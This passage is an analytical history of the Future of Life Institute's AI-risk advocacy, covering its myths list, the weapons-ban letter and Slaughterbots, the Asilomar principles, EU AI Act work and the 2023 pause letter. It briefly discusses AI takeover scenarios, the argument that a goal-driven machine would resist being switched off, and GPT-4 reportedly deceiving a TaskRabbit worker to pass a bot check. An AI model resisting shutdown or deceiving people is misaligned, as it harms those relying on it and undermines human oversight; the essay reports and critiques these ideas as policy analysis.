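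In December 2015, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, did describe the new interest in AI safety as "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also seen superhuman AI as a possible problem. They wrote that if Turing and Wiener were Luddites, along with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, "the word has lost its meaning". Four years later, Russell compared the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. These are good answers to the claim that only ignorant people worry about AI, but whether the worry is justified depends on the arguments for it.

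The institute blames the press for making the disagreement look larger than it is. Frightening stories get more clicks than balanced ones, so people who know each other's views only from quotations think they disagree more than they do. Someone who reads about Gates in a British tabloid, for instance, may believe he expects superintelligence soon. Coverage of the January letter was a clear example, as Popular Science complained at the time. But bad reporting explains only part of the disagreement. Atkinson had chaired a panel on the subject with AI experts the previous summer, according to Russell and Tegmark, and still held a very different view afterward.

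### The home-insurance argument

The institute argues that safety research need not be controversial, reusing the home-insurance comparison from the research-priorities document. It says "a modest investment" in this research is reasonable as long as the risk is "non-negligible".

The reasoning is easier to test as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and *c* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth buying if

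*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

and it breaks even when *p* = *c* / (*r* × *L*). The numbers in the following table are invented, apart from the $10 million, which is the size of Musk's gift. They assume that research removes 1% of the risk and that a long halt in AI development removes half of it.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability if the loss is $100 trillion | Break-even probability if the loss is $10,000 trillion |
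|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Long halt in AI development | $10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |

Whichever loss is assumed, the probability must be 20,000 times higher to justify the halt than to justify the research. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a thousand should, in both cases, pay for the research but reject the halt. The insurance argument therefore supports what the institute used it to argue for in 2016. The sums were modest. In August 2015, according to GiveWell, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

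The same argument could still support a halt for someone who thinks the probability is high, or who values the survival of humanity at much more than $10,000 trillion. But a large enough value would justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. Valuing lives more highly also raises the estimated harm of a halt, because the delay could deprive people of cures that advanced AI might have found. The institute itself hopes that superintelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. A case for halting AI development needs evidence about how likely the disaster is and how much a halt would reduce the danger, and the comparison with a burning house provides neither.

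The comparison also makes safety research look better than it is in one respect. An insurer pays to rebuild a house after a fire, but recovery would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Safety research has to help prevent the catastrophe, so, like a smoke alarm, it is worth having only if it works.

### Consciousness, malice and robots

The last group of myths starts from a newspaper headline in which Stephen Hawking warns that the rise of robots may be disastrous. The Future of Life Institute complains that such articles usually come with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. It jokes that they are impressive for summing up exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. That scenario combines mistakes about consciousness, evil and robots.

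The institute uses the example of a driverless car to discuss consciousness. It is a mystery whether such a car could have experiences, but a pedestrian it runs over has the same injuries either way, so the answer doesn't affect the danger. Consciousness could still matter for other reasons, such as whether people would owe a machine any consideration.

A related myth is that machines can't have goals. The institute answers it with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's movements is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and a pilot it is chasing is in danger whether or not it consciously wants anything. The example shows only that a machine can have a goal without conscious wishes. A missile has one simple goal that its designers chose, and it cannot make plans, change its methods or resist being switched off. When it hits the target, it has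 done exactly what its makers intended, so it belongs with the first danger scenario. The example leaves open whether a general-purpose AI system would have goals as steady as a missile's.

The institute uses an analogy about ants to answer the myth that AI will turn evil. People don't generally hate ants, but if they build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, the ants drown. The institute argues that a superintelligent system is by definition very good at reaching its goals, so it could harm people without any ill will if its goals conflict with theirs.

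Hawking used the comparison first, judging by the dates of the published versions. UPI (2015) reported on 8 October that he had answered questions from Reddit users, including a teacher who asked what to tell her students about AI. His reply, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. He explained that the risk was competence rather than malice, and asked her to imagine herself in charge of a green energy project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. A month later the institute's introduction repeated the passage almost word for word, without naming him. It is the institute's best-known correction of the robot headlines, which Hawking's own warnings had produced. An excerpt in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) shows that Tegmark used the sentence about malice and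 competence again in *Life 3.0*.

The anthill is a convincing example of how indifference can kill, but ants didn't build the people who flood them and had no say in what those people wanted. AI's makers choose how to train it, can test it before they release it, and may be able to keep the power to switch it off. The comparison therefore applies only if alignment and control have failed, and it doesn't show how likely that is.

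Some of the institute's critics agree that AI won't be malicious and conclude that there is little to fear. Russell quotes Yann LeCun, who argued that AI systems would have no destructive emotions, such as an instinct for self-preservation, unless people built them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thought that people who fear an AI takeover project an "alpha-male" psychology onto intelligence. Russell answers that a machine needs no instinct to protect itself, because it cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off, an argument the research-priorities document had already made. He gives the same reply to people who say they would just pull the plug. The argument is strong for machines with fixed goals, but it is less clear that a real system would reason this way, let alone succeed in resisting shutdown by people who expected it to try.

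Russell also rejects the hope that a very intelligent machine would work out the right goals for itself. He uses what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver does not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

The institute says it is concerned about intelligence with the wrong goals, with or without a robot body. The FAQ had already argued that a system with an internet connection needs no body, and the myths list adds more dramatic examples. A superhuman system might outsmart financial markets, invent things faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Each example assumes that the system is already far better than people at the task, so the examples illustrate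 what superintelligence would mean more than they show that it is coming.

The page answers the myth that machines can't control people by comparing people with tigers. It says people control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger, so if people stop being the smartest beings on the planet, "it's possible that we might also cede control". The comparison shows that strength isn't necessary for control. Intelligence alone may not be sufficient, though, and the institute's cautious wording allows for that. The cleverest people don't generally rule the rest, and a clever person who meets a tiger without a weapon is in serious trouble. People's power over tigers also depends on their numbers, tools and organisation, which took thousands of years to build up.

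The tiger argument also assumes that it makes sense to rank people, tigers and machines by intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. A machine could similarly be worse than people at some things and still take control if it was better at the things control depends on.

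After the myths, the institute lists the questions it finds worth discussing. They include what should happen to jobs, what career advice to give children, whether intelligent machines will replace people, live alongside them or merge with them, and whether people would like to create superintelligent life and spread it through the cosmos. The list does not include the question of whether AI research should slow down.

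### The position on slowing AI down

The introduction ends, just before the myths, with the institute's policy. The institute says civilisation will flourish if it wins the race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. For AI, the institute thinks the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research. The Pressenza, Futurism and 2018 blog copies contain the same words.

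Tegmark had talked about this race since the first grants. In his essay *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) also said that he was less interested in what people think about AI than in what they do about it.

The policy does not follow from the idea of a race. Wisdom can get ahead if it speeds up or if technology slows down, and the introduction gives no reason to rule out the second. Russell and Tegmark came closer to giving one in their reply to ITIF, which said that the goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. They feared that accidents would destroy public confidence and hold the field back, so they saw safety research as good for progress in AI. Their example of a local failure that could do such damage was the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in the stock market that involved automated trading. The institute probably also had a practical motive, since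 it needed the support of AI researchers, and few of them would have joined a campaign against their own work.

The plan depended on safety research finishing before human-level AI arrived. If the research takes decades and human-level AI arrives in 2045, researchers who started in 2015 had thirty years and might finish in time. If AI arrives sooner, or the research is harder than expected, the same two concerns become a reason to slow the technology down. The institute had told its readers that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, so by its own reasoning the policy could always change.

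Even in 2015, the institute did not oppose every limit. The introduction describes preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons as a short-term challenge, and the FAQ had supported a ban on offensive ones.

### ITIF's objection

ITIF published a list of AI myths in June 2016, two months before the institute did. Its five myths were that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. Both organisations complained about journalists who wanted clicks, but they disagreed about what counted as a myth. The institute regarded AI's effect on jobs as one of the real controversies that divide experts, while ITIF regarded the fear of mass unemployment as a myth.

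ITIF argued that the public understands AI poorly and that critics have filled the gap with frightening predictions, which the press repeats. It warned that policymakers may come to believe these predictions and slow AI down. That would slow growth in incomes, progress in health care and environmental protection, and improvement in many goods and services. Because ITIF saw AI systems as tools "no different than shovels or tractors", it said policymakers should do everything they can to speed up their development.

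The losses from delay are a serious point. In the insurance calculation, they count among the downsides of a halt and help explain why those downsides are so large. But they have no bearing on whether the risk is real, and the comparison with shovels assumes what it is meant to prove, since a shovel doesn't choose how to reach a goal. The FAQ had already given this answer to people who called AI just a tool.

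There was also little sign in 2016 that the warnings were hurting AI. When Atkinson raised the fear of reduced funding in December 2015, Russell and Tegmark replied that investment in AI had reached a record during the two years in which the debate had heated up. Their largest example was the billion dollars behind OpenAI, much of it from Musk, whom ITIF had criticised by name. This was a good reply about funding but a weaker one about laws, because investors can fund a field heavily for years before lawmakers turn against it. ITIF misjudged what the institute wanted at the time, but its worry that such warnings might lead to demands for slower progress was more reasonable, since the institute itself called for a pause less than seven years later.

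Russell replied at greater length in 2019 to people who thought that talking about AI's risks meant ignoring its benefits. One was Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnoses. Russell thought this was backwards. He argued that the risks exist only because the benefits give people a reason to build advanced AI, and that nobody will get those benefits unless the risks are controlled. His evidence was nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry added capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. This suggests that accidents can slow a technology far more than warnings do, though other causes, such as costs and cheaper fuels, may also have contributed to the fall.

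Pinker had argued that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies would take care of any serious risk from AI. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point out what could go wrong and find ways to prevent it, so it is hardly a reason for them to keep quiet.

Russell ended by complaining that the sceptics had failed to explain why superintelligent AI "will necessarily remain under human control". This asks too much of them, because a person can think the risk is small without believing that control is guaranteed. His individual replies are stronger than this general one. His remedy was still an engineering project to rebuild the foundations of AI so that machines would no longer pursue fixed goals, and he did not ask researchers to stop building AI in the meantime.

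## A ban for weapons and principles for general AI, 2015 to 2022

Autonomous weapons were the only kind of AI that the institute wanted governments to outlaw from the beginning. In July 2015, six months after the letter on research priorities, it helped organise another open letter calling for a ban on them. For general AI, it kept asking for research, and in 2017 it added a list of voluntary principles. It later asked for binding rules on general-purpose systems too, but these would have imposed safety duties on the companies making the systems without stopping anyone from building them.

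### The weapons letter

Stuart Russell had the idea for the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented it on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories at the launch. A slightly later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, lists 20,171 names, about one in seven of them researchers in the field. Musk, Hawking and Demis Hassabis signed both this letter and the January one.

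The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This includes an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone, because a person chooses their targets. The signatories thought militaries could have such weapons within years rather than decades. The letter now shows 34,378 signatures.

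The signatories argued that if one major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race will almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear bombs, they said, these weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every major power will be able to mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories expected the weapons to then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. They therefore called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" before the race began, but did not define "offensive" or "meaningful".

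The weapons' low cost makes them more dangerous but also makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, but a factory for armed drones may look much like one for ordinary drones. The signatories relied on precedent here. Chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

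The precedents also help explain why the institute wanted a ban on weapons but only research elsewhere. Most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, so they would lose nothing from a ban. The signatories also feared that colleagues who did build them would provoke a public backlash against AI and reduce its future benefits. Russell and Tegmark gave ITIF a similar reason for safety research a few months later. In both cases they wanted to protect AI research so that it could continue. A ban on general AI would have stopped work that researchers such as Hassabis were already doing.

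The letter had critics from the first week. Evan Ackerman argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody could stop armed robots from coming. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* says he thought the question was whether they could do better in combat than armed people and so reduce casualties. The signatories had already accepted that machines might save the lives of their owner's soldiers, but said that this would also make it easier to go to war. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh's *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* describes the danger as cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously. The two sides were partly talking about different machines. Ackerman had in mind a robot that takes a soldier's place, and such a robot might well behave better than a frightened nineteen-year-old. His argument is much weaker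 for weapons released by the thousand.

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) thanked him for making his arguments in public and announced a reply.

### Slaughterbots

By 2017 Russell thought the campaigners were failing to explain what they were worried about. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a senior US defence official telling him in all seriousness that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell wrote a one-page outline for a short film, a production company turned it into a script that kept little of the outline, and the institute paid for the filming.

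*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that carries face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. It flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in the mannequin's skull. He boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and murder members of Congress and student activists. The drones in the film are all computer-generated, but at the end Russell appears as himself and warns that building them would only require combining and miniaturising existing technologies.

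The film's main claim is that a small weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction once machines choose the targets. The number of people an attacker can kill then depends on how many machines it can buy, rather than on how many soldiers it has to aim them. Russell explained this to Crowder by comparison with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the same steps for each customer.

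Russell thought the technology was close. He reasoned that the software was probably easier to write than a self-driving car's, because a drone that missed half its targets would still be useful to an attacker. He guessed that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years.

He wanted to reach diplomats and soldiers as well as the public and the press. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that he presented the film in Geneva during a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that drew more than 70 countries. The film was a sharp change of style from the institute's earlier explainer. In its myths list a year before, the institute had made fun of articles illustrated with evil-looking robots carrying weapons, and now it was paying for a film full of killer machines. The two are consistent, since in the film people send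 the drones to kill and the machines have no plans of their own, but a casual viewer could easily miss the difference.

The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he noted that the film had over two million views and called it good propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he rejected:

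- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

The argument about defences is hard to settle. Scharre pointed out that the US government was working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Chicken wire might protect a window but would do little for a crowd in the street. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. He said a naval laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive drones would have to be waiting near every possible target. But he admitted that some of the work was classified and that he knew nothing about it.

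Scharre also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons at home. Russell had answered this point a few weeks before, telling Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand. Autonomy matters only to someone who wants to launch tens of thousands, and that takes industrial production, which a treaty can restrict. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the internet, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept the weapons out of mass production, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. This is the best argument on the makers' side, although small attacks would still be possible under a ban.

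Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn published a full reply to Scharre in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and they thought history contradicted his claim that a ban would fail. Tegmark's favourite example was the ban on biological weapons. He told Cussins that it had created such a stigma that there were almost no bioterror attacks, despite some cheating by governments. Russell thought the treaty's lack of verification was a big weakness. Bioterrorism may also be rare because pathogens are hard to make and spread, so the chemical weapons treaty is the stronger precedent.

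Events after 2018 did not settle the matter either. In a discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, one participant objected that three years had passed and nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. The institute disagreed when it released a sequel in November 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) said that the first film had received over 70 million views and told critics that "slaughterbots" had since appeared on the battlefield. By then, however, the institute was using the word for any weapon that uses AI to find and kill people without human intervention. The use of one such weapon in a war shows that the technology is possible, which Scharre had never denied,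 but it does not address his doubts about terrorists using swarms.

The institute had also made its demand more specific. It now followed the International Committee of the Red Cross in asking for a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people. Russell had mentioned a similar partial ban in 2017, one that might exclude submarine warfare and aerial combat, and had put the odds of any ban within ten years below 50%. In spring 2022, he counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty and more than a dozen working on advanced versions of the weapons (Russell, 2022).

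Some of the people involved valued the campaign partly as practice for governing general AI. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, another EA Forum post, argues that rival states and companies will one day have to coordinate over general AI and can learn how by working on weapons first. If that is right, the slow progress in Geneva was a discouraging sign for governing general AI.

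### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held its second conference, at Asilomar in California, where it set out to learn whether the people building AI agreed on how to manage the technology as a whole.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were drafted. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and dangers, listed the opinions in them and merged those that overlapped. They sent this long list to participants before the conference and revised it heavily in response to their comments. At the conference, small groups reviewed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. Everyone then voted on every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

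That threshold made the list credible but also limited what it could include. Slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block any principle, and the participants included people from the leading companies. A proposal to slow AI down would have had almost no chance of passing, and none of the 23 principles calls for a slowdown. Five of them deal with AI races, the limits of AI, and superintelligence.

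| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | Teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety | Which safety standards, and what to do if a rival refuses |
| 18. AI arms race | Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Whether to do this by treaty or by self-restraint |
| 19. Capability caution | Because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | What follows in practice |
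| 22. Recursive self-improvement | AI that improves or copies itself in ways that could lead to rapid growth must be under strict safety and control measures | Which measures, and who checks them |
| 23. Common good | Developers should create superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all of humanity | Who judges this, and how safe the system must be first |

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) were not binding. Individuals signed the document, so it committed no company or government, and it has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Most of the principles use the word "should". The one on self-improvement uses "must", but nobody is responsible for enforcing it. The last principle also implicitly allows superintelligence to be built if the purpose is good enough.

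Even on weapons, the principles are weaker than the 2015 letter, because they do not mention a ban, only that countries should avoid an arms race. The treaty is still a proposal. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials at a forum it had cosponsored were calling for negotiations to begin that November.

Some signatories had doubts about the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the one on capability caution as a scientist, but it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which could distract people from lost jobs or from a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill. He had a point about the wording, since the principle warns against assuming that AI has a ceiling but not against assuming that it has none. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University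 of Louisville, defended the imbalance, arguing that cryptographers plan for the worst case and that people who prepare for extremely capable AI lose little if they are wrong. His argument, like the home-insurance comparison, supports research but not a halt.

*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, whose writer had signed the weapons letter, makes a different complaint. It argues that the principles can mean many things because people disagree about what a healthy society is and whose values should count, and that without transparency the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret them well. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96* (2023) later recited all 23 principles, but it is a resolution, which expresses an opinion and does not bind companies.

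### Life 3.0

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, also from 2017, discusses at length, for general readers, the futures that advanced AI might bring. The title refers to stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because only evolution can change their bodies or behaviour. People are Life 2.0, because they can learn new skills but cannot redesign their bodies very much. Life 3.0 could redesign both its body and its behaviour, and it might be a machine. The book opens with a story about a team that secretly builds a superhuman AI, makes a fortune with it online and eventually takes control of the world.

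The book reuses at least one line from the myths list, the contrast between malice and competence, but covers much more. One chapter describes a dozen possible outcomes, from a friendly AI that runs the planet to human extinction, and readers are asked which they would prefer. In the scenario named after George Orwell's *1984*, superintelligence never arrives because a surveillance state has banned some kinds of AI research. The institute later presented a ban far more favorably, although its 2024 position page still recommends the book.

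### General-purpose systems in the EU AI Act

The institute's first sustained attempt to get binding rules for general AI was in Brussels. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the institute had published a letter from European AI researchers and commented on the Commission's early plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act*. The draft law set safety requirements for AI in uses with a high risk of harm, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan.

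A general-purpose system does not fit this scheme because it has no single use. The same language model can write advertisements, sort job applications and give medical advice. In the subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compare the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. If the law covers only the final use, a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for faults that only the model's maker can find or fix.

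The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. A reading note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, summarizes it as three recommendations: account for the full and future risks of AI, protect fundamental rights better, and boost AI innovation in Europe. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which often produced sentences linking Muslims to violence. With this example, the institute argued from a present harm rather than from the superintelligence discussed on its web pages.

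General-purpose systems soon became the priority, and they come first among the ten topics in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), ahead of manipulation and protection for whistleblowers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) summarizes another of the institute's papers from that spring, which argued that software spreads to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover these systems by default and make their creators share responsibility for safety. The institute also cited a warning from ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI, that leaving these systems out of the Act could stifle innovation.

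In October 2022 ten civil society organisations signed an open letter making the same request. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records their argument that only a handful of companies made such systems and that all of them had the money and expertise to comply. This was a sensible reply to fears about red tape, at least while the number of companies stayed small.

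The Future of Life Institute's 2024 position page describes its "successful push" to include foundation models (large models that others build on) in the EU AI Act. The Act does cover them, but other groups had also pushed for this. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* announced a brief with more than 50 signatories, who worried mostly about current harms. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably persuaded more lawmakers than any position paper.

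The institute still did not present these rules as a way to slow AI development. In a description that accompanies Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, it listed its two priorities in Europe as promoting the beneficial development of AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. Even in July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, assured negotiators that the fate of European AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation.

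### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The institute's policy work grew at about the time it became rich. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. He hadn't bought the coins, which had arrived in his wallet during that year's craze for joke currencies, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns*. In May he also sent over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens to a Covid relief fund in India. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) estimates that this gift was worth $1.2 billion.

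The size of the institute's share is uncertain, because the price of such a coin can collapse when someone sells a lot of it. Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI ...* (2026) reports that the institute sold its coins for roughly $500 million, while BitcoinEthereumNews gives about $500 million as the total for the institute and the Indian fund together. The institute's 2021 endowment of $665.8 million fits MEXC's account better, unless it includes unsold coins valued at a price nobody would have paid for all of them. By either account, the gift was far larger than Musk's $10 million.

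The money reportedly went to research and politics. The institute named its fellowships for AI safety researchers after Buterin, and MEXC describes a turn towards political advocacy. These reports do not show how much went to each.

The money may have changed the message. The timing fits, since the institute published its first paper on the draft AI Act within months of the gift and called for a pause less than two years later. With hundreds of millions of dollars, it could also risk annoying the industry, whereas in 2015 it had depended on the goodwill of AI researchers and a few donors. It also needs money to employ its large policy staff.

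The evidence that Buterin's gift did not change the institute's message is at least as good. The institute had demanded a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, on a small budget, and was commenting on European AI law in 2020, before Buterin's coins were worth much. For nearly two years after the gift, it asked for safety duties and said nothing about stopping AI development. Its rules keep donors such as Buterin out of decisions about its positions. Buterin has criticised campaigns for AI regulation, so he is an unlikely source of the new message. The pause letter came about a week after the release of GPT-4, which suggests that the release was a more direct cause.

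The gift most likely had more effect on how much the institute could campaign than on what it campaigned for. Board minutes from 2021 and 2022 could show otherwise if they recorded a decision to demand limits before the new language models appeared.

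## The pause letter of 2023 and the position page of 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the institute's first open letter asking companies to stop work on general AI. The institute dates it 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. DAIR (2023), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, says it was published on 28 March. Staff probably gathered signatures privately between those dates, because the letter was under embargo until somebody shared it early on social media.

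### What the signatories asked for

The signatories began by citing the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". They argued that this was not happening, because AI companies were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They then asked four questions: should people let machines flood the media with propaganda, should they automate every job, should they develop minds that might replace humanity, and should they risk losing control of civilisation? The myths list had presented similar questions in 2016 as interesting controversies, but the letter implies that the answer to each is no.

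The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute. They said that this point had come.

The 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Every major developer would have to take part, and outsiders would have to be able to verify the pause. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should make the pause compulsory. Existing products could stay on the market, and other AI research could continue. In the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, Stuart Russell complained that people had mistaken the letter for a ban on AI research.

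During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would enforce them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a precedent for this standard, but those principles only require that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". An ordinary car arguably meets that requirement without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

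Governments would set up AI regulators, track large pools of compute and make companies liable for harm. They would also fund safety research, which had been the institute's main request in 2015 and was now one of seven items.

### The FAQ and the policy paper

The Future of Life Institute added an FAQ on 31 March. The institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profit groups, and that the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign.

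The 2015 FAQ illustrated the danger with genies and other invented cases. By 2023 the staff could cite real events. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. These cases are better evidence than invented ones, but they show that AI can be misused or can deceive someone, not that it might escape human control.

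The staff's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some experiments, and at the conference they agreed on rules under which the work could safely continue. Biotechnology then made huge progress. The example is good evidence that a pause need not end progress in a field. It is weaker evidence that an AI pause can happen, since most of those biologists did not work for companies with billions of dollars at stake.

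On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute followed the pause letter with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments, which could act on it whether or not the companies paused.

| Recommendation | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Outside audits | Accredited auditors certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before release |
| Control of compute | Developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of compute |
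| National AI agencies | Each agency decides which systems need oversight, orders impact assessments and can act on the results |
| Liability | Developers of general-purpose systems face strict liability, so they pay for harm whether or not they were at fault |
| Protection against leaks | Developers put a watermark in each model so that they can identify and sue leakers |
| Safety research | Governments spend more, and reserve at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory for safety |
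| AI-generated content | Chatbots must identify themselves, and new standards help people tell synthetic media from real media |

The recommendation on compute matters most for the institute's later proposals. The institute reasoned that compute is easier to measure than talent, data or algorithms, and that only a few companies make the necessary chips. It cited an estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about eight times as much compute as the next closest model and about 71 times as much as GPT-3. Such a run needed thousands of specialised chips for months, which is hard to hide. Under the recommendation, governments would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, because some Chinese companies had got around American export rules by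 renting compute.

The paper also cites a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The old comparison with home insurance lacked this kind of evidence. With the invented figures used earlier for a long halt, a 10% risk is far above the break-even point for the larger loss (1 in 500) but below the one for the smaller loss (1 in 5). A six-month pause would sacrifice much less than a long halt but would presumably remove less of the risk.

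### No pause, but a great deal of politics

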